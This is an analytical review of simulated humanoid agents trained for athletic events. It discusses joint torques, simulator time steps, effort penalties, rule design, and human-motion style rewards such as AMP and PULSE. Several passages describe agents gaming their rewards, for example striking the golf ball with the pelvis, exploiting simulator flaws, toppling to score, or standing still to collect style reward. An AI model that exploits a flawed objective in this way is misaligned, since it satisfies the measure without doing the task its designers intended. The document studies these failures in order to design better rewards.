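Neither study of high jumpers reports joint torques, but their data allow a rough estimate. The average upward force on the ground, as a multiple of body weight, is

1 + (change in upward speed) / (g × contact time)

The male finalists' take-off foot was on the ground for 0.16 seconds. In the smaller sample from 2018, the men were moving downwards at 0.44 metres per second when that foot landed, so their vertical velocity changed by about 5.1 metres per second. That change requires an average force of 4.2 times body weight, or about 3,200 newtons for a 76-kilogram athlete. If the task-only agent spent the same time on the ground and took off at 7.8 metres per second, it would need an average force of 6.3 times body weight, or about 4,700 newtons at the same mass.

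The torque this requires at the knee depends on how far the line of the force passes from the joint. At an assumed distance of 10 centimetres, the torque would be 320 Nm for the athlete and 470 Nm for the agent. The agent's figure is just under the 500 Nm limit, but this is partly coincidence. The distance is a guess, the humanoid may not weigh 76 kilograms, the force peaks well above its average, and the agent might push with both legs.

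Still, the estimate suggests that the simulated knee is perhaps only one and a half times as strong as an elite high jumper's. Moderately superhuman legs would be enough to explain a leap of about 4 metres. The wrists, elbows and neck, by contrast, are far beyond human strength.

Studies of other athletes also link joint torque to take-off speed. *Influences of joint dynamics on take-off velocity in elite male 110-m hurdlers* found that a larger torque straightening the hip went with a faster take-off. *Effects of lower limb biomechanical characteristics on jump performance* found that the better jumpers in a group of female volleyball players produced more torque at the ankle. Both results fit the idea that a higher torque limit allows a higher jump, though neither proves that torque alone caused the difference.

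### Simplified shapes and coarse time steps

The humanoid's body parts are rigid capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and blocks, with no soft flesh to absorb an impact. A block is also a crude substitute for a foot that bends and grips. A movement that works with a block foot might make a real foot slip or hurt.

The simulations also simplify time by dividing it into steps. SMPLOlympics calculates the physics 60 times per second and lets the agent choose a new command 30 times per second, so a take-off lasting 0.16 seconds takes about ten physics steps and five decisions. *HumanoidOlympics* runs its Unitree robots at 200 physics steps and 50 decisions per second, which would divide the same take-off into 32 physics steps. *Discovering Diverse Athletic Jumping Strategies* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 600 physics steps per second for its simulated high jumper, or 96 for the same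 take-off.

Large time steps make collisions harder to calculate. A body rising at 7.8 metres per second moves 13 centimetres between steps, and a tennis ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 33 centimetres. The ball can be in front of the racket at one step and behind it at the next, so the simulator has to calculate what happened in between. Errors in this calculation can give a body speed it should not have, and reinforcement learning will reward any movement that triggers them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a flaw in the simulator.

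Luo and colleagues report nothing of this kind. They also do not describe rerunning the trained high jumper with much smaller time steps, which would be a useful check. If the jumper could no longer get near 4 metres, its leap probably depended on errors in the simulated physics. The torque estimate above gives no particular reason to suspect such an error.

### What strength leaves unexplained

PULSE provides the clearest evidence that a strong body does not have to move strangely. Luo and colleagues trained it with the same high-jump reward, humanoid and 500 Nm limit as the task-only agent. Its learned control variables steered it towards human-like movement, and it took off at roughly human speed, using little of its extra strength.

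Strength also has little to do with some of the oddest results. Hitting a golf ball with the pelvis takes no unusual strength. The table tennis player usually missed its second ball despite having an arm many times stronger than a champion's, and the javelin thrower reached less than half the human record distance.

A more direct test is to weaken the body and see whether task-only training then produces normal movement. *HumanoidOlympics* comes close to this by training simulated robots on the task alone. Its videos show the H1 doing the high jump and hurdles, and the G1 doing hurdles and penalty kicks. But the project page gives no scores for these agents and does not compare their style with the original humanoid's.

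Yin and colleagues based their simulated jumper's hip, knee and ankle torque limits on estimates for a human athlete performing a Fosbury flop. Even with this human-like leg strength, the jumper usually moved unnaturally unless a model trained on human poses guided its commands.

### Bodies driven by muscles

*MyoChallenge 2025*, a competition with 69 teams, replaced the motors with simulated muscles. The organisers published the results in May 2026. In one track, an agent had to hold a table tennis paddle and return a ball. In the other, it had to walk up to a football and score a penalty.

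The table tennis body has 63 muscles in the right arm and hand, 210 in the torso, and two further actuators that move the pelvis, or 275 actuators in all. The penalty taker has 290 muscles, with 80 in the legs and 210 in the torso. Each muscle receives a signal between 0 and 1 and pulls on the skeleton through a tendon. A muscle can't push, so moving a joint back and forth takes muscles on both sides of it.

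These bodies are much closer to human anatomy than capsules with motors, but they are still simplified:

- The table tennis player doesn't take steps. Its two extra actuators slide the pelvis around directly, and its left arm stays fixed.
- The penalty taker has no arms, so it can't use them for balance.
- The tendons do not stretch. Jumpers and kickers rely on muscles and tendons that stretch and then spring back, which the study of long jumpers describes as part of the take-off.

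The organisers first tried two standard algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, along with versions that grouped muscles together. They trained each for 10 million steps and tested it on 100 trials of the competition's easier first phase. The best table tennis agent, which also used a curriculum, returned 2% of balls. Every other agent scored zero, and none of the penalty takers learned to stand upright.

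Ten million steps is not much training. SMPLOlympics agents train on about a billion samples, and the three best table tennis teams used between 100 million and a billion steps. But Servette MyoClub, the team that won the penalty track, also trained an agent from scratch with PPO, and it never scored a goal. The same reward worked later, when the team used it to train an agent that could already walk. In this case, at least, a realistic body made the problem too hard for task-only training.

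The winning teams relied on a great deal of added structure. ActingAI, which won the table tennis event, used a physics calculation to predict the ball's path and choose the paddle's position, angle and speed. A policy trained with PPO then set 32 joint targets, and a separate controller determined which muscles to use. Servette MyoClub started with a controller trained to imitate 1.8 hours of recorded human movement, mostly walking. The competition therefore can't show how a muscle-driven body would learn to move without such guidance.

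Both winners succeeded in all 100 trials of the first phase, in which conditions hardly changed. In the final phase, the balls arrived from a much wider area and at different speeds, and most of the goalkeepers moved. ActingAI's success rate fell to 64% and Servette MyoClub's to 32%. Another table tennis team, CIAO Group, dropped from 96% to 1%. Even with a realistic body, agents evidently learned movements that worked only in the situation they had practised.

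The winning penalty taker was not very athletic either. The organisers write that it approaches the ball slowly and "produces a small kick", and they distinguish between doing well in the competition and moving like a person. The reward equalled the ball's forward speed, as long as the ball went within 45 degrees of the goal's direction, so a harder kick on target would have earned more. The weak kick might come from the walking data, the missing arms, the stiff tendons, or training that got stuck on a cautious solution. The organisers did not test these explanations separately.

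### What the effort score reveals

The competition also measured how hard the muscles worked. Its formula is

Effort = (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / n

where n is the number of muscles and each a is a muscle's activation, from 0 when it is relaxed to 1 when it is fully active. Squaring makes it expensive to use a few muscles very hard. If every muscle is half active, the effort is 0.25. If half the muscles are fully active and the rest are relaxed, it is 0.5, although the average activation is the same.

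In the final phase, effort served as a tie-break. If teams' success rates were within 10% of each other, the one with less effort ranked higher. The top three in table tennis were

| Rank | Team | Success rate | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ActingAI | 64% | 0.1306 |
| 2 | BioSyn | 60% | 0.1297 |
| 3 | LNSGroup | 61% | 0.8473 |

BioSyn finished ahead of LNSGroup despite returning slightly fewer balls. By the same rule, it should arguably have finished ahead of ActingAI too, since it used slightly less effort than ActingAI did. The organisers do not explain why it didn't.

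The two teams with nearly equal success rates, BioSyn and LNSGroup, differed more than sixfold in effort. BioSyn's score is equivalent to having every muscle 36% active, while LNSGroup's is equivalent to 92%. At that level, muscles on opposite sides of a joint must be pulling hard against each other much of the time. A person would find this exhausting, but it might be hard to see in a video of the skeleton moving. So even with realistic anatomy, agents can get similar results by using their bodies very differently.

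BioSyn's network controlled related muscles together, which its developers found reduced wasteful pulling between opposing muscles. LNSGroup did not group muscles this way, and the organisers connect its agent's high effort to this choice, which left the agent free to use each muscle independently. The difference in effort doesn't seem to come from a penalty for effort, since none of the three teams describes one among its main reward terms.

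### Would a cost for effort be enough?

An effort cost is an attractive remedy because it doesn't require recordings of people. If the reward is

task reward − w × effort

with w greater than zero, a useless movement such as the overhead arm swing lowers the score even if it doesn't slow the runner, so training should gradually reduce it. But the weight w is difficult to choose. If it is too small, the agent may ignore it, and if it is too large, the agent may do best by standing still.

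The existing evidence does not settle whether a well-chosen effort penalty would produce natural movement. Heess and colleagues' penalty failed to prevent strange gaits, but it was small. If all 21 joint commands had a size of 1, it would have subtracted 0.42 points per step, while running at full speed earned 4. Servette MyoClub found that further training with PPO greatly reduced its football penalty taker's energy use and left its scoring rate at about 34%, but the organisers do not report whether the kick looked more natural. The reward for the walking controller behind the kick also included an energy term, but it gave that term a weight of only 10% and matching human recordings 80%, so the controller's human-like gait is not evidence that saving energy is enough.

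A proper test would train otherwise identical agents with different effort penalties and compare their movements with those of real people. Neither SMPLOlympics nor *MyoChallenge 2025* includes such a test for a sport. Most research on natural movement without motion recordings concerns walking and running. Yin and colleagues note that elaborate rewards and assumptions such as left–right symmetry have improved these movements but do not carry over directly to other skills. The symmetry assumption, for example, does not suit a javelin throw or a tennis serve.

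Penalizing effort also suits walking better than most athletic events. People generally walk in a way that saves energy, so the penalty pushes an agent towards a human gait. A high jumper, however, will gladly use more energy to gain another centimetre. In golf, the penalty could even make an agent's technique less natural, since nudging the ball with the pelvis probably takes less effort than a full swing.

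## Can stricter task rules restore recognisable technique?

Rules can stop an agent from using a particular strange movement, but they rarely lead it to a recognisable technique. The task-only golfer, for example, learned its pelvis shot even though Luo and colleagues end an attempt when the ball gets too close to the body.

### Three ways to impose a rule

A designer can enforce a rule by ending the attempt or reducing the reward when the agent breaks it, or by building the scene so that the forbidden movement is impossible.

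When an attempt ends early, the agent loses the points it would have earned in the rest of it. This is a strong deterrent for a simulated hurdler near the start, when about 100 points remain, but a weak one near the finish. In golf, an attempt without club contact ends after two seconds anyway, so an agent that hasn't learned to use the club has little to lose by breaking another rule. Early termination can even encourage rule-breaking if the agent is likely to lose points for the rest of the attempt, because ending it at once avoids those losses.

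A penalty discourages a movement but still allows it, and the designer has to guess how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent keeps making the movement. If it is too large, the agent may avoid everything that risks the penalty, including the movements it needs to practise.

Changing the scene avoids this guesswork. Yin and colleagues trained their high jumper with a solid wall reaching from the ground to the height of the bar, because an unskilled jumper could otherwise pass underneath. They used an ordinary bar when they ran the trained jumper. In SMPLOlympics, the racket is fixed to the tennis player's arm, so the player can't drop it. The paddle in *MyoChallenge 2025* starts loose near the palm, so the team BioSyn had to subtract a point from its agent's reward for dropping it. But a fixed racket also rules out the two-handed backhand, a normal stroke.

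The main rules in these sports are:

| Event | What ends the attempt | Penalties | Limits in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| High jump (SMPLOlympics) | Touching the bar, failing to pass it, falling before the jump, leaving the run-up area | None | None |
| High jump (Yin and colleagues) | Touching the wall, touching the ground with anything but the take-off foot, taking over two seconds | Fast spinning, head-first landing | Solid wall under the bar |
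| Long jump and hurdles | Falling, leaving the track | None | None |
| Golf | Ball moves backwards or gets too close to the body, no club contact within two seconds, falling | None | Club replaces the hand |
| Javelin | Before release, javelin strays from the hand or from a set pose; afterwards, javelin stays too close to the hand | Small one for holding on during the throwing stage | None |
| Penalty kick | None listed | Body passes the ball's starting point | None |
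| Table tennis (*MyoChallenge 2025*) | Illegal return, ball falls too low, time runs out | Chosen by each team | Left arm fixed |

Yin and colleagues use all three methods at once. Leaving aside a term for natural poses, their reward for a jump is

completion × e^(−0.02ω) × safety

Completion is 1 if the jumper clears the bar and 0 if it doesn't, ω is the body's average rate of rotation, and safety is 0.7 for a head-first landing and 1 otherwise. If ω is in radians per second, a jumper that clears the bar with an average ω of 5 keeps 90% of its reward.

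Because the terms are multiplied, a failed jump scores zero however badly the body spins or lands. The penalties can lower the score of a successful jump, but an attempt never scores less than standing still. The penalty kick in SMPLOlympics has no such guarantee.

### The penalty kick

The humanoid starts 13 metres from the goal line, with the ball a metre in front of it. The goal is 4 metres wide and 2 metres high, and the agent has to kick the ball to a randomly chosen point inside it. Its reward depends on what the ball is doing:

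| Ball | Reward at each decision |
|---|---|
| Not getting closer to the target | 0.4 × approach − c |
| Getting closer to the target | 0.1 × ball progress + 0.1 × ball velocity + 0.8 × placement − c |

Approach is how much closer the body has moved to the ball since the last decision. Ball progress is how much closer the ball has moved to the target, and ball velocity is the ball's speed toward the target. Placement is high when the ball's predicted landing point is near the target. The last term, c, is a penalty that applies whenever the body is past the ball's starting point. Luo and colleagues don't give its size.

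As long as the ball stays still, the approach terms add up to something very simple. If d₀ is the distance from the body to the ball at the start and dₙ is the distance after n decisions, the sum is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

The intermediate distances cancel, so before discounting, the agent earns 0.4 points for each metre closer it gets overall, whether it walks, hops or crawls. Walking back and forth earns nothing extra, because each step away loses the points that the step forward earned.

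The approach term adds only a small total reward. It measures distance from the pelvis, which starts about 0.95 metres above the ground, so d₀ is roughly 1.3 metres. An agent that walks up and stands upright over the ball closes less than half a metre and earns about 0.2 points. If it crouched until its pelvis reached the ball, it would earn about 0.5. The term therefore rewards squatting on the ball more than standing in a good position to kick it.

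A good kick earns far more. Luo and colleagues do not give the formula for placement, but the similar terms in golf and tennis have a maximum of 1. If this one does too, a perfectly aimed ball would earn 0.8 points per decision. At 10 metres per second, a ball 12 metres from the goal would take 1.2 seconds, or 36 decisions, to reach it. The agent would collect about 29 points from placement alone, more than fifty times the most it can earn by approaching a ball that stays still.

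The penalty closes a loophole between the two stages. When the ball rolls towards the target, the second formula applies, and it doesn't deduct points as the gap between body and ball grows. Without the penalty, an agent could tap the ball two metres forward, wait for it to stop, collect up to 0.8 more points for walking after it, and then repeat the process. Luo and colleagues say they added the penalty to discourage dribbling and encourage kicking.

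But it also penalises clumsy attempts to kick. The ball is only a metre away, and an agent that has barely learned to balance will often stumble past the ball's starting point when it lunges. The penalty then applies at every decision. If c were 0.1, half a second on the wrong side would subtract 1.5 points, about three times the most the agent can earn for the whole approach.

Suppose that a lunge has a probability p of producing a good kick worth K points, and that a failed lunge costs C points. Compared with stopping short of the ball, lunging pays on average only if

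pK > (1 − p)C

With K = 29 and C = 1.5, p has to be above about 5%. Weak kicks also earn some reward, so the real threshold would be less sharp. But an untrained humanoid with 69 joint commands will hardly ever kick accurately by chance. PPO will then make lunging less likely, so the agent will get less of the practice that could have made lunging worthwhile.

The task-only agent scored on none of its 1,000 trials. According to *HumanoidOlympics*, it exploited the approach reward instead of learning to kick. "Exploited" is perhaps too strong. The agent earned about half a point at most when a kick could have earned dozens, so this looks more like a local optimum, as with the pelvis shot in golf.

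Luo and colleagues also connect the failure to penalties that agents trigger while exploring, but they do not report training an agent without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. HumanoidOlympics also cites the general difficulty of learning to handle objects from scratch. Agents with PULSE's learned control variables often scored under the same reward, so the rule did not make scoring impossible. A designer could perhaps help the task-only agent by introducing the penalty only after it had learned to make contact, much as the high-jump curriculum starts with a low bar.

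### Rules about the ball and rules about the body

In *MyoChallenge 2025*, the table tennis rules describe a legal return in some detail. An attempt ends if

- the ball touches the paddle more than once
- it bounces twice or rolls on the agent's side of the table
- it lands on the opponent's side without having touched the paddle
- the agent hits it properly but it does not land on the opponent's side.

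Some teams added their own rules. LNSGroup, for example, subtracted a point if the ball bounced on the agent's side after the expected moment of the hit, since an incoming ball is supposed to bounce there before the agent hits it. The team also reported that rewards for closely following a target movement could lead to contact without a valid return, so it makes sense to check separately that the return is legal.

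All of these rules concern the ball and do not restrict how the trunk turns or the arm swings. A referee would accept returns from both BioSyn's agent and LNSGroup's, even though their muscle effort is very different.

In the high jump task of Yin and colleagues, only the take-off foot may touch the ground before the landing, which rules out two-footed jumps and pushing off with the hands. To succeed, the jumper must also land with every part of its body at least 20 centimetres from the wall.

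This study comes closest to directly testing whether rules are enough. The jumper had the wall, the one-foot rule and roughly human leg strength. It also began each jump from a position that a controller had reached by imitating a recorded human run-up. Yet without the model of human poses, its successful jumps usually looked unnatural. The evidence is limited, because Yin and colleagues judged this by eye and illustrated it with only two high jumps and two jumps over a box. But it suggests that an agent can follow sensible rules, start from a humanlike position and still move strangely in the air.

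Rewarding height more directly would probably not have helped. Yin and colleagues warn that a reward for raising the body's centre of mass can teach a jumper to leap straight up instead of crossing the bar. They preferred to reward only a completed jump, which is harder to learn from but less likely to reward unintended movements.

### When a new measure brings a new exploit

Researchers had trouble defining a jump long before SMPLOlympics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from experiments that imitate natural selection. In these experiments, a program creates many candidate designs, scores each one, and produces the next generation from altered copies of the best. The score, called fitness, plays much the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning.

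Peter Krcah used evolution to breed simulated creatures that could jump. The creatures were made of connected blocks, and evolution could change their bodies as well as their movements. Krcah first defined fitness as the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but some runs produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

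To exclude towers, Krcah then redefined fitness as the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower that stands still keeps its lowest block on the ground, so it scores almost nothing.

The scores then improved nearly tenfold, but the best creatures still weren't jumping. Each was a long, thin pole with a few large blocks on top. At the start, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot, which was the block that was scored, swung high into the air.

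A humanoid can't grow into a tower or a pole, because its body is fixed in advance, but it could still exploit the second measure. An adult's feet are about two metres above the ground in a handstand, much higher than a standing jump would lift them, so an agent rewarded for the height of its feet might learn to do handstands.

Some corrections do work. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, using average speed over ten seconds as the measure of fitness. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement. After he also repaired some faults in the simulator, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving.

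Krcah's correction replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another, while Sims's removed the stored energy that had let creatures score well by falling. This difference may matter, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often a corrected measure works as intended.

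### Rules in human athletics

Human sport also forbids techniques that might work well. High jumpers must take off from one foot, and long jumpers may not somersault. With a somersault, a long jumper would not have to counteract the forward rotation from take-off, and might land with the feet further forward. SMPLOlympics lists neither rule among its conditions, so the task-only agents' leaps might be illegal even for an athlete strong enough to perform them.

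The javelin has the strictest rules on style. Under the international rules, as reproduced by BC Athletics, the sport's governing body in British Columbia, the thrower must hold the javelin at the grip with one hand and throw it over the shoulder or the upper part of the throwing arm, without slinging or hurling it. The thrower also may not turn completely around during the attempt. World Athletics, the international governing body, summarises this as a ban on turning one's back to the landing area.

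The ban rules out spinning like a discus thrower. Spinning gives an athlete a longer path over which to speed up the javelin, so it could well increase the distance, but it would also make the sharp, metal-tipped spear harder to aim.

A spin would be easy to detect in a simulator, which records the body's orientation at every step. SMPLOlympics probably prevents spinning already, because it ends the attempt if the javelin strays too far from its forward-pointing flying pose before release, and a javelin that turned with the thrower would soon do so. The task-only agent still apparently found another odd way to throw within the rules.

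Other athletics rules would also be simple to program. Until November 2021, according to World Athletics' *competition rules changes*, a long jump was a foul if the athlete touched the ground beyond the take-off line, which officials detected with a strip of plasticine. Since then, it has been a foul if any part of the shoe crosses the vertical plane above the line. The old rule had occasionally allowed a toecap to stick out over the line without leaving a mark, and World Athletics considered the new one easier to understand and judge. A simulator could apply it with a single comparison between the positions of the foot and the line.

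Athletics also relies on less precise rules. The javelin rules state that "Non-orthodox styles are not permitted", and the Olympic website's guide *Javelin throw* notes that the other throwing events have no such restriction. An official can apply this rule to a throw that nobody has seen before because they know what an orthodox throw looks like, but a program needs someone to define one for it. The task reward doesn't include that definition.

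Under World Athletics' *Competition and Technical Rules* (2022), the organisation's council may also decide cases that the rules do not cover, based on the purpose of the rules. PPO uses only the formula, so a handstand counts if the formula does not rule it out.

Even with officials and a council, a mature sport like athletics has to revise its written rules often. World Athletics' *Technical information related to the organisation of competitions* lists 14 sets of amendments between May 2023 and July 2026, though many of these may have nothing to do with technique.

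### How far rules can go

Despite these problems, rules are often worth trying first. Checking whether a second foot has touched the ground takes almost no computing time. Anyone can read the rule and confirm that the agent obeyed it, which is harder with a classifier trained to recognise human movement. Rules also need no recordings of people, which helps in events like the high jump, for which Yin and colleagues found motion capture examples difficult to obtain.

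Stricter rules work best when the designer can identify the unwanted movement exactly. If the only problem with a high jumper is that it goes under the bar, a wall below the bar solves it. If a long jumper oversteps the line, a foul rule should be enough, provided the agent still completes the jump often enough to learn.

One rule is rarely enough to correct a strange technique. Suppose a simulated hurdler waves its arms above its head, and the designer ends every attempt in which a hand rises above the shoulder. The agent could then hold its arms straight out to the sides or trail them behind its back. The designer could forbid these positions too, but would still have to deal with the trunk, the legs and the timing of each stride. Every new rule also makes it more likely that an unskilled agent will break one before it has learned anything useful.

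A sport's rulebook can be short because athletes already have habits, coaches, and muscles that tire. They don't need a rule against running with their arms stretched out to the sides, so the rules only have to settle the few points on which the sport wants everyone to agree. An agent trained only on the task starts without these influences. To get a recognisable hurdler from rules alone, a designer would have to specify acceptable positions for most of the joints throughout the stride, and the easiest way to find those positions would be to record a person hurdling.

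## Does human motion data restore recognisable technique?

Human motion data can give agents a recognisable technique, but the result depends heavily on how the agent uses the data. In SMPLOlympics, agents that received extra reward for looking human (AMP) mostly failed at track and field, because looking human was easier than competing. Agents that drew on a library of learned human movements (PULSE) completed every track and field event in every trial, but their times and distances were modest.

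### How AMP rewards human-like movement

AMP trains two neural networks side by side, a policy that controls the humanoid and a classifier that learns to distinguish short snippets of recorded human movement from snippets of the agent's movement. The agent earns a high style reward when the classifier labels its movement as a recording.

In the original version by Peng and colleagues, a snippet consists of two consecutive moments a thirtieth of a second apart. The classifier receives the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It receives no information about the task, such as whether there is a hurdle in front of the humanoid.

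The classifier gives each snippet a score, D. Training pushes D towards 1 for recordings and towards −1 for the agent's movements by reducing the average of

(D(recording) − 1)² + (D(agent) + 1)²

A further term stops the classifier from reacting too sharply to small changes in the recorded movements, which Peng and colleagues found vital for stable training. The agent's style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

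A snippet with a score of 1 earns a full point, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing. The total reward is then

0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

For example, if no recorded runner swings an arm overhead, the classifier soon learns to spot that movement, and the agent loses style reward until it stops. The classifier keeps training as the agent improves, so it has to find subtler differences between the agent's motion and the recordings.

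The recordings don't have to show the whole task. Peng and colleagues gave one agent clips of people walking and clips of people punching, and it learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed anyone doing both. But an agent's performance still depends on what the clips contain. On a task that required moving at a range of speeds, an agent given clips of walking, jogging and running earned 90% of the maximum task reward. An agent given only walking clips never learned to run and earned 46%.

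The classifier also doesn't learn to recognise natural movement in general. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) reused a classifier that had trained alongside one agent, unchanged, to train another agent on a different running task. They measured style with the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of movements, scaled so that 1 is the distance between two samples of the human recordings. An agent that ran to a goal scored 1.91 with its own classifier and 316 with the reused one, which was worse than an agent with no style reward (233). A likely reason is that a classifier learns to recognise the faults of the agent it trains with, and a new agent can make different ones.

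### How PULSE builds human movement into the controls

PULSE uses human motion recordings to change what the agent controls, but doesn't change its reward. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024) built it in three stages, described in *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control*.

The team first trained an imitator, a policy that learns to copy recorded movement, on 11,313 sequences (about 40 hours) from the AMASS library. At each step, the imitator receives the state of the simulated body and the recorded person's pose in the next frame, and it is rewarded for matching that pose. Whenever progress stalled, the team gave it more practice on the clips it still got wrong. It eventually followed every clip, meaning that the average distance between its joints and the recorded ones never exceeded half a metre.

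The next stage, called distillation, transfers the imitator's skills to a simpler set of controls. An encoder compresses the body's state and the next pose into a code of 32 numbers. A decoder then turns that code and the body's state into the usual 69 joint commands. Both networks practise in the simulator while the imitator supplies the command it would have given. Training reduces

(imitator's command − decoder's command)² + a × (change in code since the last step)² + b × (distance between the code and the prior's guess)

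where a and b are weights. The middle term makes the codes change smoothly over time. The prior in the last term is another small network, which guesses from the body's state alone which codes are likely to come next. Someone standing still and someone halfway through a flip have very different options, so the guess depends on the body's state.

Finally, the team freezes the decoder and the prior, so that they no longer change, and drops the encoder. A new policy then learns a sport using only the task reward. At each decision it outputs 32 numbers, and the joint commands are

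decoder(body state, prior's guess + policy's output)

If the policy outputs zeros, the humanoid follows the prior's guess and makes a likely human movement. The random variation that PPO adds to the policy's output therefore changes how the whole body steps or leans, which gives the agent much better movements to learn from. In an agent trained only on the task, the same variation would jerk 69 joint angles independently. In one test, where the humanoid had to follow the positions of a virtual reality headset and two hand controllers, leaving out the prior's guess reduced the success rate from 93.4% to 18.1%.

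The compression loses some detail. After distillation, the humanoid could still follow 99.8% of the AMASS training clips, but its average joint error rose from 27 to 39 millimetres. PULSE also can't guarantee natural movement, because a policy can output codes unlike any the decoder was trained on. Peng and colleagues had already warned that earlier latent action spaces could produce unnatural movement in this way.

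### Results in track and field

Luo and colleagues report the following results for the two methods, from 1,000 trials of each trained agent:

| Event | AMP | PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| High jump, 1 m bar | 0% success | 100%, 2.01 m |
| High jump, 1.5 m bar | 0% | 100%, 1.98 m |
| Long jump | 0% | 100%, 5.1 m |
| 110 m hurdles | 0%, average distance 13.24 m | 100%, 17.76 s |
| Javelin | 0.31%, 2.03 m | 100%, 9.63 m |

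The PULSE agents moved in recognisably human ways. The hurdler cleared hurdles naturally, the javelin thrower learned to jump to gain momentum, and the high jumper went over the bar in something like a Fosbury flop. The PULSE agents were also more reliable than the task-only agents, which failed in nearly half of their long jumps and hurdles races.

But the PULSE agents' results were far below champion level. Luo and colleagues call the hurdler's time competitive by human standards, but the agent would still be about 30 metres from the line when a runner at the record pace of 12.8 seconds finished. The PULSE agent's javelin throw was less than a quarter as long as the task-only agent's. The team attributes the modest results to the lack of specialised athletic movements in AMASS. The decoder learned from recordings of people walking, dancing and exercising, which didn't include a javelin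 thrower's run-up.

The comparison with AMP is not quite fair, because PULSE had learned from the whole AMASS training set, while the AMP agents for track and field had only its walking and running clips. Luo and colleagues could not add clips of real athletes, because software failed to recover coherent movement from broadcasts in which both the athlete and the camera move quickly. The javelin may be an exception, since *HumanoidOlympics* mentions throwing clips from video. AMP might have done better with the full library, or the extra clips might have given it even more easy movements to copy.

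### When looking human pays better than competing

In the high jump, long jump and hurdles, the AMP agents barely attempted the events. *HumanoidOlympics* describes all three as standing still, but at least two of them moved. The paper says the long jumper often walked slowly to the line and did not leap. The hurdler covered 13.24 metres on average, about half a metre short of the first hurdle.

Luo and colleagues explain that when a task is too hard, the agent collects style reward with a simple movement instead. The hurdles reward shows how tempting this is. A whole race is worth 110 points, or 55 after the 0.5 weighting. A humanoid that stands exactly like a person earns up to 0.5 points of style reward per decision, or 15 points per second. In under four seconds of standing, it earns as much as the entire race would add. (This assumes the original style formula. Some later versions of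 AMP use one with no upper limit, which could make standing even more attractive.)

A good hurdler would collect both rewards, but the agent has to become a good hurdler first, and a fall ends the attempt. Consider an agent in front of a hurdle with at least ten seconds left. With the discount factor of 0.99, standing still is worth about 50 points. Running on at 5 metres per second would add only about 8 points for progress. If p is the probability of clearing the hurdle, and a failed jump ends in a fall, then jumping pays only if

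p × 58 > 50

so p has to be above roughly 86%. This is generous to the jump, because it ignores the other hurdles and assumes that hurdling looks as human to the classifier as standing does. With no hurdling clips among the recordings, it probably doesn't.

Equal weights therefore don't give the two rewards equal influence, since the task reward is much larger in some events than in others. Before weighting, the typical amounts per decision are:

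| Event | Task reward | Most style reward | What the AMP agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles, at 5 m/s | 0.17 | 1 | Stopped before the first hurdle |
| Tennis, after contact | 1 to 2 | 1 | Moved naturally between shots, oddly at contact |
| Golf, after a good shot | About 3 | 1 | Hit the ball every time, ignored style |

The golfer failed in the opposite way to the hurdler. *HumanoidOlympics* reports that the golfer optimised only the task reward and ignored the golf clips, as one would expect when the task reward has three times the weight of the style reward. However, Luo and colleagues did not vary the weights, so this explanation is untested.

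The long jump fits the pattern less well. Standing a metre past the line would have earned far more than any style reward, and the humanoid could have walked there. Luo and colleagues do not explain why it didn't, but perhaps the agent stopped before it discovered those points, or the program ended attempts in which it walked over the line.

In tennis, the AMP player returned more balls than any other agent, 3.95 per trial, but they landed 5.3 metres from the target on average. A miss ends the attempt, so the agent had to keep returning the ball to continue collecting style reward, but it gained little from aiming. It also had little incentive to avoid an unnatural stroke, because an odd movement lasting a fifth of a second would lose it at most 3 points of weighted style reward, while two more seconds of play can earn it 30.

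The style reward can fail even without a competing task, because the agent can settle for an easy behaviour that looks human enough. Peng and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate a front flip, and it learned to shuffle forwards, which kept it from falling. When they removed joint velocities from the classifier's input, an agent meant to roll along the ground sometimes held a fixed pose there instead.

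### Changing how the rewards combine

Designers can adjust the weights, but there is no reason to expect one setting to work for every sport. A style weight low enough to get the hurdler moving would reduce the influence of style on the golfer even further. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) describes setting the balance by hand before training robots to use tools.

Multiplying the rewards removes the incentive to stand still. Cheng and colleagues use the following formula for walking and running, leaving aside a factor for smooth commands:

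task reward × (β + (1 − β) × style reward)

An agent that makes no progress now receives no reward, however human it looks. The constant β lets the agent receive task reward early in training, when every movement looks bad. If β is 0.3, for example, an agent with no style reward still receives 30% of its task reward, so it can learn to do the task badly and then improve its form.

For tennis, the team estimates each action's advantage separately for the task and for style, puts the two estimates on the same scale, and then adds them. This prevents the task reward from outweighing the style reward just because the designer chose larger numbers for it.

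Neither method helps much if the style reward favours the wrong movement. AMP's classifier would give a perfect backhand a high score even if the ball were still on the other side of the net, where the stroke would be useless. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the classifier three further inputs: where the racket should meet the ball, which way the ball should leave, and how much time remains until contact. The classifier can then compare the agent with players who were about to hit a similar ball.

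They tested this on a simulated Unitree G1 with 500 strokes taken from video, totalling 24 minutes including mirrored copies. Their own method, FMP, replaces the classifier with a generative model. The model mixes the agent's last 0.2 seconds of movement with random noise, then reconstructs it as a similar human movement that suits the incoming ball. The closer the agent's movement is to the reconstruction, the more style reward it earns.

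| Agent | Balls struck | Landing error | Distance from human movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | 3% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
| AMP with ball information | 59% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
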